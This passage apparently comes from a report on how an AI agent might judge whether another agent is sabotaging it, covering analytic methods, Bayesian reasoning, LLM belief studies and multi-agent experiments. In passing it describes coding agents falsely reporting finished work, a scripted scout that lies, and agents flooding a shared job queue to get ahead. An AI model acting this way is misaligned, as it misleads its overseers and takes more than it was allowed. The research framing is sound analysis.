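Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organization. They randomly assigned 25 to take a half-day course in the method and then use it, while the other 25 worked however they liked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the same analysts' written work in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, so the two papers report a single experiment.

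The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts knew how common each of twelve traits was in each tribe and which of those traits the man had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities are 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
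|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve traits as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
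| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |

(Some totals are below 25 because not every analyst's answer allowed the comparison.)

ACH helped the analysts judge which evidence was useful. Their ratings of each trait's usefulness matched its mathematical value much more closely than the other group's did (an average correlation of 0.68 against 0.17). But the trial showed no benefit in the accuracy of their conclusions. The differences in the last two rows of the table are small enough to be chance, although a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible.

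Ignoring the sizes of the tribes was a serious omission. Given the task's figures, an analyst who weighed all twelve traits perfectly but left out the sizes would have put Acanda, the smallest tribe, slightly ahead of Conda. ACH has no step for considering such background information, so an agent that uses it to investigate damage could overlook how rare sabotage is among its colleagues.

The trial also revealed a problem with listing explanations. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. Psychologists call this the *unpacking effect*. People give several possibilities more probability in total when they judge each one separately. An agent that lists three kinds of sabotage and one kind of accident could therefore make sabotage seem more likely just by dividing it up. Part of the error is easy to correct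 by dividing each probability by the analyst's total. When Mandel and colleagues did this, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 13.

Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. The participants were 7 intelligence staff and 39 staff and students of King's College London, according to a reader's notes on the annotation website Hypothesis (2024). ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. With so few participants, the trial had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the result is weak evidence that the method does nothing.

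Two other trials also had mixed or negative results. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, studied 24 people and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no analyst experience but not in experienced analysts, partly because the experienced analysts had shown less bias from the start. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, had 191 law students choose 6 of 24 questions to ask about a criminal suspect. Students with and without ACH both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias for the method to remove.

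### The case for keeping the method

Defenders can cite the Federation of American Scientists (2006), which reports that Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in 2000 and found a significant advantage for ACH. They can also object that the task with the tribes was unrealistic, because real analysts seldom receive exact percentages and answers they know to be true. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. Their reply isn't entirely convincing, since a table may be most useful when there is too much messy evidence to keep in mind.

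Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with more realistic evidence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases that used words such as "likely" instead of exact numbers and included informants of varying reliability. Participants who used ACH were no more consistent in their probabilities than those who didn't. They also tended to treat evidence that favored neither explanation as if it favored one. But the participants were not intelligence analysts, and the experiment tested the consistency of their answers, not their accuracy.

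Another reply is that analysts often did not follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts in the tribe experiment ranked the tribes by negative evidence alone, so the trial tested ACH as analysts use it in practice. But following that rule more strictly would not necessarily have helped, because the rule discards useful evidence. The reader on Hypothesis defends the rule better, arguing that it may stop people from counting evidence for a favorite explanation when the same evidence supports its rivals.

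Heuer's chapter also recommends ACH for controversial questions because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered. Such a record could help a person who later has to review an agent's decision to lock out a colleague. However, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own tables, so a reviewer who relied on those tables would have misunderstood their reasons.

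In these trials, the experimenters usually supplied the explanations, which is the most important limit for studying how agents miss one. Dhami and colleagues named all four tribes in the task, so an analyst could overlook the right one only by misreading. Their review of earlier work describes one small test of whether ACH helps people produce explanations. It involved 27 junior engineers, and those who used ACH did not consistently produce more explanations than those who used one of two other techniques. The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. The experiments give little reason to use the scoring rule, but they don't show whether a written list helps an agent think of an explanation it would otherwise miss.

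### Trials with language models

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 988 cases drawn from research papers, financial filings, accident investigations and reports on computer failures, with the conclusions removed. For practical cases, such as a computer failure, the models had to propose several explanations and ways to check them. For scientific cases, each model proposed one main hypothesis. Another model compared the answers in pairs and rated them on qualities such as support from the facts, breadth and usefulness. Its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

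The researchers ran each model once without aids and once with a choice of 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including ACH. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 rating points with the techniques, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. For comparison, about 360 points separated the best and worst models without aids. Weaker models did not reliably gain more than stronger ones. In some cases, the techniques led a model to shorten its list of explanations, although ACH is meant to broaden it.

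Because the models could choose and combine techniques, these results don't show the effect of ACH alone. The ratings also measured how good the proposed explanations looked, not whether they included the true cause. Few of the cases depended on another agent's motives. Still, Zhong and colleagues give a good reason to test a technique on each model before relying on it, and to keep the model's first list so that a reviewer can see what it later dropped.

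*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in heavy-vehicle software that uses only some of the same ideas. Several language-model analysts examine an incident in separate sessions, using different techniques. One technique compares the places and times where the problem occurred with those where it could have occurred but did not. Each analyst must record evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. An agent whose setting keeps getting changed back could follow the same rule before accusing anyone of sabotage. It would then have to record, as evidence against sabotage, that the changes came openly from a colleague's account.

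## Weighing the evidence for each explanation

A list of explanations does not show how probable each one is. Heuer's scoring rule leaves out both the evidence for an explanation and how common each kind of event is. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, uses both.

### Bayes' rule and five reversals

For each explanation, the rule needs a *prior*, which is its probability before the evidence, and a *likelihood*, which is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total for all the explanations gives the *posterior*, the probability after the evidence. For explanations *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, and evidence *E*:

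P(*H*ᵢ | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) P(*H*ᵢ) / Σⱼ P(*E* | *H*ⱼ) P(*H*ⱼ)

Suppose an agent changes a setting in a shared file five times and each time finds that something has changed it back. The priors and likelihoods below are invented.

| | Sabotage | Colleague with conflicting instructions | Automatic process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood of one reversal | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
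| Likelihood of five reversals | 0.590 | 0.328 | 0.002 |
| Prior × likelihood of five | 0.0295 | 0.1147 | 0.0015 |
| Posterior | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Sabotage has risen from 5% to 20%, but the colleague is still almost four times as likely. The reversals mostly count against the automatic process. Each one is three times as likely under sabotage as under the process, so five multiply the odds between them by 243. But each is only 1.125 times as likely under sabotage as under the colleague, so five multiply those odds by just 1.8, and the colleague was seven times as likely to begin with. It would take seventeen reversals in a row to make sabotage more likely than the colleague. Whether 20% is enough to justify a lockout depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

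The result depends heavily on the priors. An agent that ignored them and gave each of the three explanations a prior of one third would put sabotage at 64% after the same five reversals. Most of the British analysts who used Heuer's method made a similar mistake by leaving out the sizes of the four tribes. An agent without records of past incidents may have no good prior, in which case it should report a range of posteriors. A prior of 0.01 for sabotage would give 5% and a prior of 0.20 would give 55%, with the other priors scaled in proportion.

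### Where the likelihoods come from

The agent can derive numbers such as its 0.9 and 0.8 by *inverse planning*. It works out how a sensible actor with each goal would behave in the same situation, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actual behavior. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people judge goals in this way.

In their model, actors usually choose efficient actions, and a parameter, β, sets how reliably they do. Suppose an actor can reach a goal by a route of 10 steps or one of 12, and the probability of each route is proportional to *e* raised to −β times its number of steps. With β = 2, the actor takes the shorter route 98% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so only 55% of the time, so an observer can infer little about what it wants from the route it takes.

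Sixteen people watched a dot, described as an alien, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animation stopped at various points, and they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the best routes to goals A and B were the same until the dot had passed a wall, and people rated the two goals about equally likely until then. In other mazes, the wall had a gap that a dot heading for B should have gone through. People who saw the dot go around the wall instead gave B a much lower probability, even though its path was the same as before. The model that best matched their ratings allowed the dot to change its goal along the way.

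An action that somebody could have taken but didn't is evidence too. A saboteur with access to the shared file could have deleted it. If a saboteur would have done no more than restore the old value in half of cases, while a colleague or a script would always have done just that, the probability of sabotage falls from 20% to 11%.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to actors whose goal is to help or obstruct someone else. Such an actor's behavior depends on the other party's goal, so the agent could test for sabotage by leaving the setting alone and getting the same result another way. A saboteur would have reason to interfere again, but a colleague whose instructions concern only the setting would not.

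Baker et al. made the task easier than most judgments of intent. They told participants that every dot was heading for a marked goal, and they assumed in their model that the dot could see the whole maze. An agent judging a colleague doesn't know the full list of goals or what the colleague has seen.

### A missing explanation

Now suppose the agent never thinks of the colleague. The priors for sabotage and the automatic process, rescaled to add up to 1, become 0.08 and 0.92. After five reversals, the probability of sabotage is 95%. The agent's arithmetic is correct, and the result doesn't show that an explanation is missing. Five reversals are so unlikely under the automatic process that sabotage receives nearly all the probability that would have gone to the colleague explanation.

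Statisticians call it *misspecification* when the true explanation is missing from the list or its likelihoods are wrong. More evidence does not necessarily help. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of the available options even when none of them is true. These are the options with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, which measures how much worse an option predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended this kind of result to much larger models.

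If a colleague reverses the change 80% of the time, this divergence is 0.04 for sabotage, which predicts 90%, and 0.53 for the automatic process, which predicts 30%. The posterior will therefore move towards sabotage. Suppose the agent finds 16 reversals in 20 checks. Without the colleague on its list of explanations, it would put the odds of sabotage at about 1,500 to 1. With the colleague included, it would assign 94% to the colleague and 6% to sabotage, partly because the four times the setting survived are evidence against a saboteur.

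Checking whether its favorite explanation predicts the data well may not reveal the agent's mistake here. A saboteur who reverses 90% of changes would produce 16 or fewer reversals in 20 changes about 13% of the time, so a count that low would give the agent little reason to doubt sabotage. Adding "something else" to the list of explanations would help only if the agent could estimate how likely the reversals are under it, which is difficult for an explanation nobody has described.

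Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle when several options are equally close to the truth. Suppose an agent watching tosses of a fair coin considers only two explanations, that the coin lands heads 25% of the time or that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favor of the second explanation, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten heads would be unremarkable, but it would put the odds at about 59,000 to 1. A later run of tails could reverse them. The agent would be nearly certain of one explanation or the other most of the time, even though both are wrong.

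### Counting one decision five times

The figures in the table use the likelihood of one reversal raised to the fifth power, which is correct only if the five reversals are independent under each explanation. But whoever changed the setting back may have decided once and stuck to it. If so, the last four reversals add no evidence, and the agent should use the likelihood of a single reversal. The probabilities are then 9% for sabotage, 55% for the colleague and 36% for the automatic process.

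| Probability of sabotage | Colleague on the list | Colleague missing |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent reversals | 20% | 95% |
| One decision, repeated | 9% | 20% |

In this table, neither mistake takes sabotage above 20% by itself, but together they take it to 95%. This holds if the automatic process is a script that follows a fixed rule, because it would then repeat itself just as a person would. If the script instead runs at random, with a 30% chance each time, five reversals in a row are strong evidence against it. Sabotage would then be at 14% with the colleague on the list and 97% without, so omitting the colleague would be enough by itself to make the agent nearly certain of sabotage. The agent should estimate the probability of the whole sequence under each explanation, and multiply the probabilities of individual events only where those events are independent.

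The opposite mistake is to connect unrelated events, as some of Cloudflare's engineers did with the status page.

### Evidence that cannot separate the rivals

An observation that is equally likely under two explanations doesn't change their relative odds, however often it occurs. The reversals are almost equally likely whether the other agent is a saboteur or a colleague, so each one barely changes the odds.

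Repeated observations can also mislead an agent whose likelihoods are slightly wrong. If saboteurs and colleagues reverse changes equally often, no number of reversals should affect the odds between them. But an agent that keeps using likelihoods of 0.9 for saboteurs and 0.8 for colleagues would put the probability of sabotage at 98% after 50 reversals in a row.

One strong piece of evidence can change the agent's estimate more than many weak ones. Suppose the agent learns that the changes came openly from the colleague's account, an observation with a probability of 0.9 if the colleague made them and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of sabotage then falls from 20% to less than 3%.

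### Whether behavior can reveal a goal at all

Inverse planning depends heavily on an assumption about how well others pursue their goals, as research on *inverse reinforcement learning* shows. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer an actor's aims from its behavior by looking for a *reward function*, which scores how good each situation or action is for the actor. Ng and Russell found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions fit the same behavior, even if the actor is known to behave optimally. For example, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed behavior does much better than the alternatives. They also favored simple reward functions, which are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans*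 explains.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers actors that may not behave optimally. It describes an actor by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. A planner could produce π whatever the reward function is, so behavior alone cannot rule out any goal.

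Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination that fits the behavior does not work either. For any planner *p*, there is an opposite planner −*p* that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Combining −*p* with −*R* therefore produces the same behavior as combining *p* with *R*, and is almost as simple, although the goal is the opposite. A competent saboteur who wants the agent's change gone would reverse it five times, and so would a helper who wants the change to stay but always does the wrong thing. Watching for longer would not distinguish them, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the actor would do in every situation.

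Few people would take the incompetent helper explanation seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reason for dismissing it does not come from the behavior. Observers dismiss it because of assumptions they add, such as that others are roughly competent. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. Participants in Baker and colleagues' study could often identify a goal after a few steps, but only because they expected sensible movement and had three goals to choose from.

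The result also does not apply to reading a language-model agent's instructions, which are usually written down, because reading them is not inference from behavior.

Assuming that these agents are competent can still lead a partner to misjudge their intentions. When one of Khatua and colleagues' coding agents wrongly reported that it had finished its work, a partner that assumed competence might reasonably have concluded that the agent had lied, even though it may only have failed.

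### What language models infer about an opponent

In a game, researchers can compare a model's beliefs about an opponent with the truth. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used games to examine separately what models infer, report and do. It tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal workings are open to inspection, on three games.

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose between A and B at the same moment. Both know the payoffs and all past moves, but the model has to estimate how often its opponent plays A.
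- In an extended version of Kuhn poker, three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The model has to infer an opponent's card.
- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to hide not knowing it. Each player gives a one-word clue. The hidden facts are the secret word and the chameleon's identity.

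To find out what a model had inferred, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple statistical models that predict a hidden fact from the language model's internal state just before it chooses a move. They call the probe's prediction the model's *internal belief*, and the model's answer when asked directly its *verbal belief*. Internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal beliefs in four of five tasks. The exception was the secret-word task, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

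The comparison favors the probes, because they were trained on the correct answers to many games and the models were not. The researchers partly addressed this by training the same kind of predictor on the raw moves and payoffs. That predictor stayed near chance on the harder tasks, so the models must have computed something that the probes could detect. This result does not show that the models use that information when they choose a move.

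In the test most relevant to intent, the model was told that its opponent was one of two types. When the types differed only in how often they played A, probes of the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when the opponent's habits also depended on the color of the round. When the types differed in their payoffs, so that the model had to infer what the opponent wanted, accuracy stayed low and was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the larger models chose good moves most often in this last version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without working out the opponent's type.

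Models may also give too much weight to early and late evidence. In round 15 of the matrix game, probes recovered the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's internal state most easily, and the middle moves least easily. The order of moves should not matter against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this pattern by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between. But they measured how easily a probe could read each move, which is only indirect evidence of how much each move affected the model's judgment.

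The researchers then checked whether beliefs changed by the right amount after each move. If an opponent of type *z* plays action *a* with probability π_*z*(*a*), Bayes' rule changes the log odds of type *z* over type *z*′ by log[π_*z*(*a*) / π_*z*′(*a*)]. A given move should therefore change the log odds by the same amount in round 15 as in round 1. The correlation between this correct change and the change in internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix game, and by the third turn in the other two games. Llama's early changes in the matrix game were about the right size, but later ones were too small.

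### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues also found a *belief-action gap*, a mismatch between what an agent believes or reports and what it does. For each matrix game, they calculated which move would earn the most if the model's internal belief were true. That move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

The 95% includes every game with any gain, however small, but the gains were large for at least one model. Llama's own play closed only 34% of the distance between random moves and the best possible ones. Acting on its internal beliefs would have closed 96% of the remaining distance. Verbal beliefs showed the same pattern, so the gap between beliefs and play does not depend on the probes.

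Part of the cause was a bias toward the letter A. Llama usually gave the best move a high probability when it was labeled A and a much lower one when it was labeled B, and the bias followed the letter when the researchers swapped the labels. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced this bias and strongly affected the models' moves, but did not reliably raise their payoffs. The researchers also tried to change the models' beliefs directly by altering their internal states. This moved their play in the intended direction in about 70% of matrix games, where chance would give 50%, but had no clear effect on gpt-oss in poker.

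Newer commercial models did better. The researchers could test only the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the companies do not give access to the models' internal states. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost all the tests and mostly lost the bias towards particular letters. Their updates still became less accurate as the game went on, though more slowly. The researchers measured the payoff gap only for GPT-5.4 mini, which would have earned more by acting on its stated beliefs in 8.5% of games with two possible moves and 28.1% of games with three. The 95% figure comes from older open models in one simple game, so it shouldn't be applied to current models.

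### Poker and smaller models

Ilanyan and Jain (2026), in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 answers from Llama-3.1-70B about what its opponent might hold in two-player poker. They compared these with two calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model gave very weak hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. The same neglect of base rates would raise the estimated probability of sabotage from 20% to 64% in the shared-file example.

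The model changed its beliefs as play went on, but by three to six times too much, and the changes barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). Its answers were also slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions.

Sobotka and colleagues found that the same model eventually changed its beliefs too little. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since one concerns stated beliefs in poker and the other mainly internal beliefs in a different game. But they suggest that telling such a model to update more, or less, would not fix the problem. The model has to learn which observations justify a large change in belief, and training it on examples of correct Bayesian updating is one way to try to teach this.

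*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) found a similar gap between belief and action in three small models (12 to 14 billion parameters) across five games. A model would have had to move 25% to 29% of the probability in its stated belief to match the belief calculated for an opponent playing almost perfectly. The models put 39% to 53% of their probability on moves that made sense given their stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance. Kingston and colleagues asked for the move and the belief in separate queries, so a model may have acted on a different belief from the one it reported.

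### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

A model that can predict what someone with a given goal would do should also be able to infer the goal from the action. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o's answers in the two directions agree. The researchers asked it to predict which container a character would take fruit from, given the character's beliefs and desires. They then applied Bayes' rule to these predictions to calculate what GPT-4o should infer about beliefs and desires from each choice. Its actual inferences did not positively correlate with the calculated ones. In an equivalent story about films, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs. "No coherence" is therefore a little too strong, but GPT-4o was clearly not applying Bayes' rule to its own predictions.

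Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had GPT-4o propose 20 explanations and estimate how likely each action was under each one, then used an ordinary program to apply Bayes' rule. In their test, a character leaves an open Chinese restaurant, walks to where the Japanese restaurant comes into view, finds it closed and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the character prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. The combined method gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o estimated the probabilities directly.

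When the Japanese restaurant was open and the character still turned back, the combined method gave the same explanation a probability of only 0.3%. It had taken into account what the character could see at each step, and an agent judging a colleague needs to do the same. The test used one older model and ten runs per condition, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to newer models or less tidy situations. The program also can't correct a bad list of explanations. If GPT-4o had left the colleague out of the example with the shared file, the program would have reported sabotage at 95%, so anyone relying on such a figure also needs to see which explanations were considered.

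## Combining reports from several observers

The agent whose setting keeps changing back could ask other agents what they have seen. Their reports will help if they include facts the agent lacks, such as a colleague's instructions. But if the others have seen the same reversals and drawn the same conclusion, their agreement may only make the agent surer of a mistake.

### Facts that only one member knows

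Psychologists study this problem with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the facts that everyone has favor a wrong choice and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the members. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had university students read about three invented candidates for student body president and choose one in groups of four. Candidate A had twice as many good points as either rival. Every member read the full profiles in some groups, while in others each member read only part of them, although the four together had every fact.

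| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad |

Each member knew a different two of A's good points, but all knew the same four bad ones. Of the 18 groups with full profiles, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. Those 38 include groups from a second version, in which early support was split between B and C. Discussion did not correct the first impression. In the version shown in the table, B was the favorite of 61% of the students before the discussion and 75% after it, even though the instructions had warned them that other members might have different information.

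Stasser and Titus attribute the result to which facts get mentioned in the discussion. A fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, students with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but not significantly more of its bad points, which the others could have told them.

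A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarized in *Consilience* (2026), found the same pattern across many studies. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three choose between two professors. The groups spent more of their time on facts that everyone knew, which may make a group feel more certain, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

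### Language models with divided facts

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026. Groups of four agents, all copies of one model, chose between two options in settings such as hiring, investment and buying property. The facts they shared favored the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the choice in favor of the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

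An independent test of older models had a similar result. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave 65 hidden-profile tasks to 15 models from four families. Groups averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best groups, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Unlike the students, these agents were not warned that others might know different things.

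To find out where the groups failed, Li and colleagues then made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message on 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could therefore use the facts once they had them, and had failed mainly because nobody mentioned them. Instructing the agents to share everything only partly solved this, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 23% to 47% on three tasks.

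Adding more observers does not reliably help either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. However, the two group sizes worked on different tasks, and only a handful of each. Thomson Reuters describes a game in which each agent sees a small piece of a flag. Sixteen agents could work out together that the flag was French, but 64 split into camps, one of which insisted it was Peruvian.

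Groups often appoint someone to argue against the majority, but the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the model. One dissenting agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

A short procedure worked better than ordinary discussion for all three models Li and colleagues tested. For two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from less than 18% to between 73% and 80%. The usual gain is probably smaller, because these 18 tasks seem to have been unusually hard for groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the full set of 65 with ordinary discussion.

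### One liar among four scouts

Sharing every fact is riskier when a member of the group may be lying. In Anthropic's other experiment, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted programs, called scouts, that each described part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered, and nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, the lies would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

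As lying became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible score. For comparison, Anthropic calculated how well an agent would do if it ignored a scout once two others contradicted it.

No single level of suspicion works both against the lying scout and in a hidden profile. An agent that believes a report only if a second source confirms it would reject most of the scout's reports. In a hidden profile, it would also reject every decisive fact, because only one member knows each one. An agent that believes every report would use the decisive facts but also accept the scout's lies.

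An agent can do better by asking whether the other sources could have seen the same thing. Suppose each source tells the truth 90% of the time, and one of them reports that the TypeScript agent has orders from a user. Before the report, the probability of such orders was 50%.

| | Each source is truthful 90% of the time | Each source is truthful 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else could have seen the orders | 90% | 60% |
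| Two others read the same file and report no such orders | 10% | 40% |

The percentages in the table are the probabilities that the orders exist. In the second row, with sources that are truthful 90% of the time, the probability that the first source is right and the others are wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for the reverse. An agent should believe the same report in one case and disbelieve it in the other. An agent that trusted every source less would be closer to 50% in both cases, and so would learn less from either set of reports.

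If the two others had only concluded that the TypeScript agent was a saboteur, this would not contradict the report, since they might have concluded the same without knowing about the orders. But a liar who understood this could make only claims that nobody else can check. The agent needs confirmation of such a claim from someone the source does not control, such as the user who supposedly gave the orders. Full disclosure succeeded in the tests by Li and colleagues, but all the agents there were honest, so the tests do not show that it would work with a liar in the group.

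### How many faulty members a group can tolerate

Computer scientists have an exact answer to a narrower question: how many unreliable members a group can have and still agree. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

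Three generals cannot guarantee this if one is a traitor. Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why with two cases. In both, the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat".

- If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- If the commander is the traitor, he really did tell Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has heard exactly the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the order he received and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things.

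With a fourth general, the group can tolerate one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said to him, and then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions, which form a majority. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

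In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so it needs seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. If members can add unforgeable signatures to their messages, a solution exists for any number of faulty members. These results assume that messages arrive correctly and that members can detect a missing message, which the machines in Fischer and colleagues' proof could not do.

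### Copies that make the same mistake

The bound protects a group only while the number of faulty members stays within it. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of mistaking a colleague for a saboteur, and that an agent that does so counts as faulty.

| Agents | Faulty agents the group can tolerate | Chance of exceeding the limit if errors are independent | Chance if all the agents err together |
|---|---|---|---|
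| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 10% |

Adding independent observers makes the group safer, but adding copies that always err together makes no difference. When the copies err, they all follow the protocol correctly and still agree on a mistaken verdict of sabotage. Signatures would not help, because they prove who sent a message but not that it is true. Real copies probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since they share a model but may have seen different things.

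In the experiment with conflicting instructions, the three copies would probably have blamed sabotage if they had voted early, but reporting their instructions to each other would have exposed the conflict. Copies working as a group should therefore share what they have each observed or been told before any of them offers a conclusion. An agent that hears the same conclusion from several copies with the same evidence should count it only once, just as the five reversals that came from one decision should count once.

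Anthropic found other signs that copies choose alike. When it asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all tried to get ahead by sending requests rapidly. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The agents in these experiments made similar choices, not similar mistakes about intent. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

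### Reading messages before acting

Agents in the hidden-profile tests received whatever the others chose to disclose, but agents in the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues could act before reading their messages. Each team member served one user and could message the other members, while the coordinator served all the users. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

| Environment | What the users shared | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
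|---|---|---|---|---|
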